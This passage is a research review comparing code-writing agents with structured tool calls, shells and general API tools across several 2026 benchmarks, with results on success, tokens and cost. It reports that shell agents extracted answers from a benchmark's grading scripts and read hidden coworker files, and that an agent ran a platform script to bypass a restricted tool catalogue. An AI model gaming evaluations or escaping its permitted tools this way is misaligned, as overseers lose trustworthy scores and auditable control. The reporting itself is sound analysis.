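An agent can also deal with an unknown result by running a few lines, looking at the output and continuing. Many code agents instead write the whole job as one program. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. They used 34 tasks on ten servers from *MCP-Bench*, a set of tasks that use real MCP servers. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. The code agent looked up the relevant tools, wrote one program, and wrote another if the first failed.

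The agent that made single calls often took dozens of turns, while the code agent usually finished after one or two programs. Code also used fewer tokens and less time on average. Three judges, all based on GPT-4o, gave the two agents similar marks for completing tasks that needed one or two servers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had done much worse with code in the test by Patel and colleagues. The similar marks here further suggest that the wrapping around the program caused those losses. Marks from a language model are weaker evidence than inspecting the resulting data, because a judge may miss a plausible but incorrect total.

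Code did worse on some of the three-server tasks because the model made a mistake in planning the whole program, such as leaving out a conditional branch. An agent making single calls could notice the problem and adjust. With only four such tasks, we can't tell how common this is. Single calls also sometimes did better on open-ended work with Wikipedia and Reddit, where the agent has to read, summarise and refine. Code was faster on average but had more unusually slow runs, mainly because the agent spent a long time looking for tools. Felendler and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the format by the structure of the task, especially since running generated code also allows new kinds of attack.

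Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *I-PTC*, compared single calls with one-shot and interactive programs. Each one-shot program starts in a fresh environment, while the interactive programs share a persistent one, like the cells of a notebook. The interactive agent also looks up tool descriptions only when it needs them. An updating agent adds short corrections to those descriptions after every ten tasks, based on the errors that occurred.

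The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote 240 tasks for ten simulated services, including calendars, restaurant reviews, grocery deliveries and payments. The median task needs 51 tool calls. Fixed programs check the answer and, where relevant, the final state of the service. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Success: single calls | Success: one-shot | Success: interactive | Tokens: single calls | Tokens: one-shot | Tokens: interactive |
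|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% | 78,000 | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1% | 59.1% | 68.0% | 123,000 | 72,000 | 45,000 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.9% | 37.3% | 46.4% | 85,000 | 57,000 | 53,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 167,000 | 95,000 | 65,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.8% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 552,000 | 122,000 | 85,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 145,000 | 88,000 | 67,000 |
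| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 172,000 | 184,000 | 85,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 139,000 | 218,000 | 112,000 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 43.5% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 232,000 | 180,000 | 118,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28.1% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 130,000 | 169,000 | 110,000 |

Averaged over the models, single calls solved 33% of tasks, one-shot programs 70% and interactive programs 72%. Nearly all the improvement came from switching from single calls to programs. Interaction raised the scores of seven of the ten models, by up to nine points, and lowered them for both Claude models and Qwen.

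The size of the gap between single calls and programs depends a good deal on the set-up. Mao and colleagues deliberately chose long workflows and revised tasks that were trivial in every format. Their structured agent makes one call per turn. The GPT models also ran without reasoning in all three formats, because the OpenAI interface they used did not allow reasoning and tools together. This probably hurt single calls most, since the model then has to combine dozens of results without working through them. Many agents stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged 31 tool calls per task with single calls and 83 with one-shot programs.

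Mao and colleagues ran a side experiment that helps answer an objection to the CodeAct study, that Python gives an agent a calculator as well as a new format. They gave agents making single calls a Python interpreter that could do calculations but could not call the tools. This made the interpreter much less useful, because the model had to copy every tool result into it. GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% with the interpreter and 18.6% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.9% to 51.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 10.8% to 39.4%, still far below the 71.3% it reached with one-shot programs. Access to arithmetic can therefore explain only part of the gain, and none of it for GPT-5.4.

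The researchers also tested the parts of the interactive design separately on two models. For GPT-5.4 mini, adding description lookup to one-shot programs raised the score from 59.1% to 65.8%, while adding only the persistent environment raised it to 61.3%. Most of that model's gain therefore came from looking up tool descriptions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all these variants scored within three points of each other, which is close to the variation between runs.

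Persistence had a clearer effect when the user asked a follow-up question. Interactive programs still had the data from the first answer in memory, so they used four to eight tool calls for the second answer, while one-shot programs used 27 to 31. When a tool failed the first time and worked on a retry, interactive programs scored about seven to twelve points higher than one-shot programs on the three models that the researchers examined in detail.

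Very small models did slightly worse with either kind of program than with single calls. In the Qwen3.5 family, the version with two billion parameters solved 10.3% of tasks with single calls and 8.9% with one-shot programs. From four billion parameters upward, the models did better with programs. At 27 billion, the model solved 79.4% of tasks with programs and 62.6% with single calls.

### When a step limit decides the result

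As in the CodeAct experiments, a limit on turns or calls can penalise an agent that makes one call at a time. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a project that generated example runs for training in both formats, with one call per step in JSON. Of the 7,979 JSON runs that the project discarded, 25.76% had run out of steps, compared with 0.02% of the discarded Python runs. A judge had rejected similar shares of the discarded runs for incorrect work, 43% in JSON and 41% in Python.

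In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to act in blocks of code that call MCP tools. As a baseline, they trained the same models to make single calls, with examples generated from the same tasks by the same teacher model. They set a limit of 50 tool calls. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on MCP servers, the smaller model's success rate was 33.3% with code and 20.9% with single calls, and the larger model's was 35.3% with code and 24.2% with single calls. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain for the smaller model, from 9.9%, but that starting figure is for an untrained model, so the gain includes the benefit of training.

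The percentages are consistent with a test of 153 tasks, on which the two models together solved 36 more with code than with structured calls. Financial analysis accounts for 21 of those 36, and web search for four. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals for the gain from code would be about 2 to 22 percentage points for the smaller model and 1 to 21 for the larger. Code therefore probably helps, but we know little about how much.

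The limit of 50 calls probably counted a block of code as one call, which would also have favored code. With code, the smaller model used about 48 tools per task in only 21 calls, compared with 27 tools when it made single calls. Some of its extra successes with code may have come from doing more work within the same limit.

More work per turn can also make an agent stop checking its results. Du and colleagues found that premature final answers rose from 29.8% of failures with single calls to 54.9% with code. Part of this rise comes from other errors becoming rarer. But if these shares describe the smaller model's failures on the 153 tasks, the number of premature answers also rose, from about 36 to 56. Du and colleagues suggest that a compact result made the model overconfident. In their prompt, they tell the model to call tools one by one when the next step depends on interpreting a result,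 or when later steps rely on output whose structure is unclear. The smaller model scored lower when trained to choose between code blocks and ordinary calls than when it used blocks for everything (26.9% against 33.3%), so mixing the formats may be harder for a small model.

The best evidence for a current frontier model comes from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots in 700 trials. The agent had the same functions in both formats, such as moving an arm, closing a gripper and locating an object. Robot control suits programs better than browser control does, even though each movement depends on how the last one turned out, because a program can check whether the gripper is holding something and try again without a new turn. The environment was persistent, so the agent could also stop and look at a camera image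 between programs.

Success rose from 63.1% with single calls to 71.7% with code, a relative increase of 14%, which is the figure in the paper's title. Only the code agent succeeded in 96 trials, and only the single-call agent succeeded in 36. That difference is too large to be chance if the trials are independent, but the 700 trials cover only 140 tasks. In 52 of the 96 trials that only the code agent won, the single-call agent had reached its limit of 40 or 100 model calls. Excluding those 52 trials reduces code's lead to 44 to 36, but this correction is one-sided, because the code agent may also have reached its limit in some of the 36 trials it lost. Still, a large part of the gain in success comes from the code agent doing more before it reaches the limit, so a deployer who sets a higher limit may see a smaller gain.

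### Success, turns and tokens

In these studies, code generally improved success more on tasks that took more work. The gain was largest on the Berkeley tasks, which took a median of 51 calls, and moderate on the robot tasks. It was close to zero for Gemma in the simulated office, on most of MCP-Bench, and in the workplace comparison by Mak and colleagues, where programs limited to the same catalogue mainly saved tokens. This suggests that code helps more by letting an agent finish jobs it would otherwise abandon or run out of room to complete than by improving individual decisions. Task length can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen gained far more than Gemma on identical tasks.

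The most consistent finding is that code reduces the number of turns, though the size of the reduction varies widely. On robot trials that both agents completed, code reduced the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7. In the HyperTool experiment, turns fell only from 28.8 to 21.8, because 44% of the trained model's code blocks made only one call each. Tool calls did not fall along with turns there or in the Berkeley study, where the agents using code called the tools more often. Code could therefore increase the bill if a service charges per request, or reach the limit sooner if a service restricts the rate of requests.

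Token use usually fell with code, but one-shot programs used more tokens than single calls on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. In web search, Du and colleagues' smaller model also used 60% more tokens with code, and it solved one more task out of 50. Where code did save tokens, much of the saving came from loading fewer tool descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini used 129,000 tokens per task in a persistent environment without description lookup, which was more than it used with single calls, and adding the lookup reduced this to 44,000. When Rai increased the simulated office's catalogue to 200 tools, Qwen used 148,000 tokens per task with JSON and 7,800 with code. At 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted into the JSON agent's context. These figures come from only ten tasks, and tool search would have avoided much of the JSON agent's token use.

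Si and colleagues separate the effect of fewer turns from that of a shorter context. On one group of robot tasks, code used 4.5 times fewer input tokens than single calls, because it needed 2.5 times fewer model calls and 1.8 times fewer tokens per call. Returning less information to the single-call agent did not reproduce this benefit. When the researchers changed that agent to receive camera images only on request, it made more calls and used about as many tokens as before, and its success rate fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. Over all the trials that both agents completed, code used 65% fewer input tokens but cost only 55% less, partly because caching had already made the repeated text cheaper.

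Counting only completed tasks leaves out the tokens and money spent on failed runs. When Si and colleagues included failed runs on the simplest kitchen tasks, single calls used only 1.1 times as many input tokens as code, and the two agents cost about the same. Claude Opus 4.7 used 7% more tokens per attempt with one-shot programs than with single calls, but it succeeded more often, so it used about 219,000 tokens per solved task instead of 278,000. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, tokens per solved task were almost equal in the two formats.

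Running time did not always rise and fall with the number of turns or tokens. One-shot programs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's average time per task from 118 seconds to 45, but raised GPT-5.4 mini's from 14 to 19. A few of GPT-5.4 mini's programs searched through every possibility, and in one run that Mao and colleagues measured, executing code took 39% of the total time, compared with 0.2% with interactive programs.

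## Separating the code format from the powers of a shell

When an agent with a shell beats one that makes structured calls, the reason may be its wider access rather than the code format. Mak and colleagues help separate these effects by comparing five interfaces, including one that lets the model write programs that can call only the catalogue.

### Two simulated workplaces

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with 174 tasks that involve four services (GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for project tracking and RocketChat for messages) and 17 coworkers played by GPT-5. In one task, the agent screens the résumés in ownCloud against hiring requirements in RocketChat. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet.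 Both benchmarks give partial credit, so these scores are higher than the share of tasks that the agents fully solved:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured calls | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs over the same catalogue | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
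| Shell and structured calls | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and saved scripts | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Changing only the format, from structured calls to programs, raised Opus's score on TheAgentCompany by eight points and lowered the other three scores by up to two points. In a task-by-task comparison that pooled both models, programs scored 3.5 points higher than structured calls on TheAgentCompany (95% interval 0.8 to 6.2) and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents (−3.9 to 0.9).

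These effects are much smaller than the effect Mao and colleagues found on the Berkeley tasks, which needed a median of 51 tool calls. Task length may explain much of the difference. The structured agents here made only about 14 calls per task, and a typical program made two, so a loop would have few calls to repeat. On the APEX-Agents tasks where structured agents made the most calls, programs scored higher on average, but the evidence is weak because most of the intervals in that analysis include zero.

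Programs did reduce token use in every case:

| Benchmark and model | Tokens: structured | Tokens: programs | Tokens: shell | Cost: structured | Cost: programs | Cost: shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 945,000 | 406,000 | 264,000 | $1.20 | $0.64 | $0.37 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 465,000 | 242,000 | 377,000 | $0.66 | $0.54 | $0.56 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 397,000 | 337,000 | 215,000 | $0.73 | $0.61 | $0.48 |
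| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 328,000 | 256,000 | 176,000 | $0.52 | $0.48 | $0.40 |

In three of the four cases, cost fell by a smaller percentage than the token count did. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 used 48% fewer tokens with programs but cost only 18% less, because about nine-tenths of the input tokens it saved would have been cheap cached ones and because it wrote more output.

### What else the shell changes

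The shell outscored structured calls by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 on APEX-Agents. It outscored programs that called tools from the same catalogue by 21.2 and 7.7 points. On TheAgentCompany, letting the model write programs therefore accounted for about 3.4 points of the shell's lead, and replacing the catalogue with a shell accounted for the rest. On APEX-Agents, programs scored 1.5 points below structured calls, so the code format contributed nothing to the lead.

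Those 21 points combine the effects of two changes, because the agent also switched from Python functions to shell commands. But the difference in what the agents could do was large. TheAgentCompany has no tool catalogue of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools. Six of them list folders, read files, and write plain text, Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in the local workspace, but none of the 60 runs a program. An agent with these tools can commit a bug fix to GitLab, but it has no direct way to run the code and see whether the fix works, as it could with a shell. The gap between interfaces was widest in software engineering, as we would expect if being able to run code matters.

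The researchers acknowledge that their catalogue doesn't cover everything the shell could reach. If a task needs an operation missing from the catalogue, an agent limited to the catalogue will fail however well it writes structured calls or programs. Agents that made structured calls failed mostly by leaving work incomplete or by running into access and environment errors. Either could result from missing tools or from the model misusing the tools it has. A larger catalogue might therefore narrow the shell's lead without changing the format. The smaller gap on APEX-Agents, which came with its own 20 tools, is consistent with this. However, its tasks also depend more on professional judgement, and its agents mostly failed by omitting requirements or misapplying rules, whichever interface they had.

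Some of the extra powers a shell gives an agent are unrelated to the task. During development, agents with a shell found the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and extracted answers from them. Others read the files that define the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworker files before the reported runs. Any shortcut they missed would still inflate the scores of agents with a shell.

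Giving shell agents the structured tools as well changed their scores by −0.6 and −0.2 points, both indistinguishable from zero. For these two models, the tools apparently added little to what the shell could already do.

### Failed programs and failed calls

On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of program executions reported success, compared with 93.3% of structured calls. The percentages use different units, because a structured call is a single operation, while an execution can include several catalogue calls and the code that connects them. A program that fetches three files and crashes on the fourth counts as one failure. An agent that made the same four requests as structured calls would record three successes and one failure.

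If each catalogue call succeeds 93.3% of the time, independently of the others, a program with two calls succeeds $0.933^2 = 87\%$ of the time. The difference in units would then explain about six of the 28 points. A program would need about six calls for its success rate to fall to 65%. Some programs made more than the typical two calls, but mistakes in the connecting code probably account for much of the remaining gap.

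A wrong guess about the data a tool returns would produce such mistakes, as it did in Rai's simulated office. Mak and colleagues don't report whether their stubs described the returned data, so we can't tell how often this happened. On APEX-Agents, 86.2% of executions succeeded, compared with 90.9% of structured calls. The rate for executions is higher than the same calculation predicts, so the low rate on TheAgentCompany isn't a general property of programs.

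Shell calls on TheAgentCompany reported success 92.1% of the time, even though a typical call contained four commands. Part of the contrast may come from how Python and Bash handle errors. Python stops at the first uncaught error, whereas Bash normally continues and reports the status of the last command. If the harness relied on that status, some of the shell calls that counted as successes included failed commands.

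Failed executions use up turns, but they don't have to ruin a task, and Opus scored higher with programs on TheAgentCompany despite them. At the typical numbers of calls per task, an agent writing programs would have about three failed executions, compared with about one for an agent making structured calls.

### A structured tool with wider reach

If agents with a shell do better because of what they can access, an agent with structured tools should do as well once it has the same access. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested this on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for business records. One agent used publicly available MCP servers, with 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and seven for ERPNext. Another used a terminal to send its own requests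 to each platform's programming interface (API).

The researchers, who work at the company ServiceNow, then added an agent with a single structured tool that could send any request to the platform's API. It had no shell and no filesystem, and it couldn't write programs. For the earlier travel task, a call to such a tool might look like this:

```json
{"name": "api_call",
 "arguments": {"method": "GET",
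               "path": "/employees/E07/expenses",
               "query": {"quarter": "Q3"}}}
```

These are the results over all three platforms:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6: success | Sonnet 4.6: cost per task | Opus 4.6: success | Opus 4.6: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

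The general tool, which used no code, matched the terminal's success at about a quarter of the cost with Sonnet and a fifth with Opus. On these tasks, the terminal succeeded more often than the catalogue only because it had wider access.

The catalogues limited agents in two ways. First, they lacked some operations. The ServiceNow server had no tool for ordering an item, for example, and such gaps made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. On the 444 tasks that the catalogues did allow, Sonnet's success rate rose to 51.6% with the catalogues and stayed at 72.7% with the terminal, which removes about half of the original 40-point gap. Bechard and colleagues attribute the rest to the second problem, tools that were too narrow. A tool for creating a support ticket might accept a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens, so a task that needs one of the missing fields is impossible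 even though the catalogue lists the right operation.

The tool catalogue also did not reliably confine the agent. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, no tool exposed the data the agent needed, so it used the available tools to create a script on the platform, then ran it. The agent was acting in code through a structured interface, and Bechard and colleagues point out that this left a less auditable record.

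Programs had little chance to help in this test. Most tasks needed only a few API requests, and 97.3% of Sonnet's terminal calls on ServiceNow used `curl`, a command for sending web requests. The researchers expect the general tool to do worse on bulk updates, where a script can loop over dozens of records, and on large results, which a terminal agent can save to a file and filter. Both are common in the long tasks where programs did best in other studies.

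Shell commands also create quoting problems. A web request often carries JSON, which is full of quotation marks, inside a command that also uses quotation marks. Terminal agents that could keep notes between tasks repeatedly wrote themselves warnings about this. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) documents two pairs of runs by OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, with the same model and random seed. In one pair, the agent with only a shell spent ten steps recovering from an apostrophe in a note, while the agent that also had structured tools wrote the file in one call. In the other, quoting errors kept the shell agent from reading a database's structure, and it then stored null values in fields that should have held empty text. Two selected cases can't show how common the problem is.

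### Coding agents with only one tool

Coding agents allow a different test, because they normally have a shell from the start. Researchers can take away the structured tools and leave the agent's powers almost unchanged. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5. Each agent worked in three set-ups:

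- In the standard set-up, it had its usual tools, including a shell and tools for editing files.
- In the shell set-up, it lost the editing tools.
- In the code set-up, it had a single tool, `execute_code`, which ran Python and shell commands in a persistent environment.

The agents attempted 93 computation tasks, which the researchers wrote, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source Python project and hidden tests check the result. They attempted each task three times in each set-up. The table compares the code set-up with the cheaper of the other two:

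| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost | p-value for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% | below 0.001 |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 | −6.7% | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench | Codex CLI | +0.3 | −19.9% | below 0.001 |

Only the 24.6% and 19.9% savings are statistically significant. Both remain significant when every token is billed at full price, at 24.4% and 17.8%.

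The experiment tests whether an agent that can run code does better without its structured tools. It can't show what code adds to an agent that lacks it, because all three set-ups could already run code. None of the differences in pass rate is significant, and on at least 91% of the tasks in each row, the agent usually passed in all three set-ups or in none of them. We would expect this if success depends mainly on what an agent can do, since that was nearly the same in all three set-ups.

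#### Why Claude Code's cost rose on SWE-bench

Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the way the agent edits files. An editing tool needs little more than the old text and its replacement:

```json
{"name": "Edit",
 "arguments": {"file_path": "travel.py",
               "old_string": "spent > limit",
               "new_string": "spent >= limit"}}
```

With only `execute_code`, the model has to write a script for the same change:

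```python
from pathlib import Path
path = Path("travel.py")
text = path.read_text()
assert text.count("spent > limit") == 1
path.write_text(text.replace("spent > limit", "spent >= limit"))
```

Claude Code wrote 39.9% more output tokens on SWE-bench in the code set-up than in the standard one, and the increase tended to be larger on tasks where it wrote more editing text. It wrote 2,650 extra tokens on the half of the tasks with smaller patches and 6,378 on the half with larger ones. But the researchers' regression line predicts 3,993 extra tokens even for a patch of zero length, so much of the extra output must have a cause other than the amount of editing text.

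Their other explanation is failed runs. On the 49 tasks that Claude Code usually passed in every set-up, the extra cost shrank from 14.4% to 4.1%, although the agent still used 44% more output tokens. The rest of the increase came from tasks that the agent failed in at least one set-up, where it can keep working for a long time without reaching a solution. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of coding agents on one software task, also found that failed runs used more input tokens, with a median of 181,806 compared with 81,510 for completed runs. The 14.4% increase could itself be due to chance, so any explanation of it is tentative, but the increase in output tokens is well established.

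#### Why Codex became cheaper

On SWE-bench, Codex read 24.8% fewer input tokens in the code set-up. Yang and colleagues credit shorter results and batching, in which one script replaces several calls. Their evidence for batching is inconsistent. In the introduction, they report about 2.5 tool calls per turn with code and 1.0 without it, but their averages for whole runs imply 0.95 with code and 1.26 without. The number of turns hardly changed (18.0 against 18.2), because standard Codex can already send several commands at once.

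Shorter results look like the better explanation, since a few very long results early in a run can add a lot of input. The typical result was about the same length in both set-ups, but the longest 1% were at least 16,736 characters with code and 40,154 without. On one task that both agents solved, the standard agent's broad search hit Codex's limit on the length of a result, while the code agent's narrower search returned 1,514 characters.

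Codex cost 4.8% more with a shell but no editing tools than in the standard set-up, so having fewer tools did not save money by itself.

The Codex results also depend on how well the agent followed instructions. Claude Code has a setting that disables tools, but Codex had none for its file-patching tool, so Yang and colleagues restricted that tool's use only through the prompt. They checked 110 SWE-bench runs and found four uses of the patching tool in the code set-up, compared with 344 in the standard one. This suggests the agent mostly complied, but the check counted only registered uses of that tool and would miss edits made in other ways. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored their assigned interface, so the researchers withheld the credentials needed to use the wrong one.

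#### Python against the shell

A larger study, *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), also compared coding agents with similar powers. It ran three models ten times on each of 65 software problems. An agent that wrote only Python solved about as many problems as one that used only a shell, but took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens. Both agents acted in code, so even the choice of language can greatly change how many steps and tokens an agent needs.

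Supplementing the shell with a few structured tools for searching, viewing and editing files made success more repeatable, though the average success rate stayed about the same. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the chance of solving a problem in all of nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was two or three percentage points. A team that runs the same kind of job every day may care more about repeatability than about the average.

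### How much belongs to each

The choice of agent can affect cost more than the choice of interface. Alier Forment and colleagues ran seven harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on a six-step task that included creating a branch and opening a pull request. Two minimal harnesses with no MCP support were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when all seven used only the command line. In the harnesses that supported both interfaces, MCP cost 0.43 to 29 times as much as the command line. These ratios are rough because the study used only one task and ran most configurations once, but they are far larger than the cost changes that Yang and colleagues measured.

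The model matters too, even when the harness and the available actions stay fixed. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) had six models take the same actions in three simulated environments, either as MCP-style calls or as typed commands. Neither notation allowed loops. Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and structured calls in eight. For one small model, Qwen3-14B, commands scored 36.6 points higher on household tasks but 4.9 points lower on online shopping. Neither notation had a general advantage in these results, though a particular model can be very sensitive to the choice.

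On the workplace tasks, most of the shell's advantage comes from the actions it makes available. They account for up to 21 points of its 25-point lead over structured calls on TheAgentCompany, and for all of its lead on the three business platforms. Changing only the format changed scores by −2 to +8 points. These results apply to tasks with about a dozen calls, and the Berkeley results suggest that the format can matter far more when a task needs dozens of calls.

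The token savings come more clearly from the code format itself, since programs that used an unchanged set of tools took 15% to 57% fewer tokens. Whether this lowers the cost seems to depend on the agent, since Claude Code and Codex had opposite results on SWE-bench.

A team whose agent keeps failing because it lacks a tool may therefore gain more from a general API tool than from a new action format. Such a tool can do almost anything its credentials allow, so the team would have to restrict the account it uses. Bechard and colleagues recommend the same for terminal agents, because a list of permitted commands offers little protection once it includes `curl`.

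## What training on each format shows

Most comparisons so far have prompted existing models to act in one format or the other. These tests can't settle which format is better, because every model was already trained on some mixture of ordinary code and tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, for example, tested 14 models as released by Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't disclose that mixture. If a model scores higher with code, the format may be better, or the vendor may have trained the model more on code.

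*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) showed how much such practice can matter. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on MiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simulated web pages. The harness described each page in a JSON object, with fields for the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. After training, the model succeeded on 85.0% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields and changed nothing else, its success rate fell to 19.2%, a larger drop than any gap between formats in the Berkeley study. Showing the menu of actions as a list made almost no difference (86.0%).

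In a second experiment, a new harness let the model make two clicks in one action, a simple version of how a program combines steps. The trained model performed worse when the researchers moved it to this harness. They then trained one copy further with single clicks and another with batched clicks, on the same budget. The batched copy performed better, so the researchers would have rejected the better interface if they had only prompted the original model.

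Mu and colleagues split an agent's return $J$ (its expected reward, less a penalty for drifting from a reference model) into two parts. One is the ceiling $C$, the best return that any model could reach in that harness. The other is the mismatch $M$, which is what this particular model loses by using the harness badly. For two formats, this gives

$$J_{\text{code}} - J_{\text{JSON}} = (C_{\text{code}} - C_{\text{JSON}}) - (M_{\text{code}} - M_{\text{JSON}})$$

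A prompting experiment measures only the left side of the equation. The first bracket is the part due to the formats themselves. Training within a format changes only $M$. The equation is exact, but the experiments used a tiny model on toy tasks, so the mismatch may be much smaller in a frontier model.

Other studies show signs of the same problem. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes high scores on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, largely to training under one fixed harness. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), training a small set of added weights worked better than retraining the whole model. The researchers suggest that training only the added weights preserved the model's existing tool-use skills.

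### CodeActAgent

The CodeAct study included an early attempt to train open models to act in code. Wang and colleagues built a training set called CodeActInstruct from five existing datasets, which covered web questions, competition mathematics, programming problems, questions about tables, and ALFWorld chores. They favoured hard problems, for instance by dropping the easier mathematics and keeping the largest tables. GPT-3.5 and two Claude models then attempted the problems in code over several turns, and GPT-4 tried some of the problems the others had failed.

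Wang and colleagues kept successful runs of more than two turns. They particularly wanted runs in which the agent made an error and then corrected it, and they removed any in which every execution failed. These final filters discarded only 259 of 7,398 runs, so the earlier steps did most of the selecting. The remaining 7,139 runs made up about 16% of the training text, and 69,230 general conversations and reasoning examples made up the rest. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on this mixture and called the results CodeActAgent. They also trained copies without CodeActInstruct:

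| Model | Code: MINT | Text: MiniWoB++ | Text: ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 11.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2, general data only | 15.5 | 36.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 2, CodeActAgent | 20.4 | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 9.7 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Mistral, general data only | 23.0 | 47.8 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, CodeActAgent | 32.4 | 46.2 | 15.9 |

Training on CodeActInstruct raised Llama 2's score by five points and Mistral's by nine on the parts of MINT, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks, that don't overlap with the training data. On M3ToolEval, the study's own benchmark of whole tasks, the trained Mistral solved 10 of 82 tasks, up from none, while the trained Llama 2 still solved none. Wang and colleagues found strange text in the Llama 2 outputs and suspected it came from the model's pretraining.

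"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" also concludes that training on code generalizes to text actions, because the Llama 2 version of CodeActAgent did about as well in text as AgentLM, which other researchers had trained for text actions. But the copies trained only on general data did better than CodeActAgent on three of the four text scores, so the improvement in text must have come mainly from the general data.

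Wang and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to act by writing code from a few thousand examples. They didn't train a second model on the same problems in JSON, so the study doesn't show whether the model would have learned more from structured calls.

### Examples in both formats

*Simulate to Generalize*, a paper from Apple researchers, produced training examples in both formats. It started with 65 invented applications offering 1,062 functions, none of which had working software behind it. One language model played both the agent and the applications, answering each call with a plausible response that agreed with what had happened so far. A different model then judged whether each completed run had solved its task.

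The step-limit figures from earlier (25.76% of discarded JSON runs and 0.02% of discarded Python runs) are shares of the failures, not failure rates. A share depends on how many other things went wrong, so it can hide a difference or exaggerate one. Dividing the published counts by the number of tasks gives the rates:

| Why the run was discarded | JSON: share of discarded runs | JSON: share of all tasks | Python: share of discarded runs | Python: share of all tasks |
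|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejected the result | 42.9% | 22.5% | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| Agent ran out of steps | 25.8% | 13.5% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Agent used an unexpected application | 20.7% | 10.8% | 22.1% | 8.9% |
| Simulator failed | 9.1% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 11.4% |
| Agent's model failed to run | 1.6% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Total | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 40.4% |

The judge rejected JSON runs on 22.5% of tasks and Python runs on 16.7%, although rejections look equally common when measured as shares. Among completed runs, the judge rejected 32.1% in JSON and 21.9% in Python.

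Simulator failures were more common in Python by either measure, but they are weak evidence about the agent. They occur when the simulator can't write a valid response after several attempts, or when one program makes so many calls that the simulator times out. Real software would handle most of the loops that overwhelmed the simulator. Python runs also made more simulated calls per task, about 14.7 compared with 4.5 for JSON runs. If the published call counts cover all the runs, the simulator failed slightly less often per thousand calls in Python (7.8 times) than in JSON (10.6).

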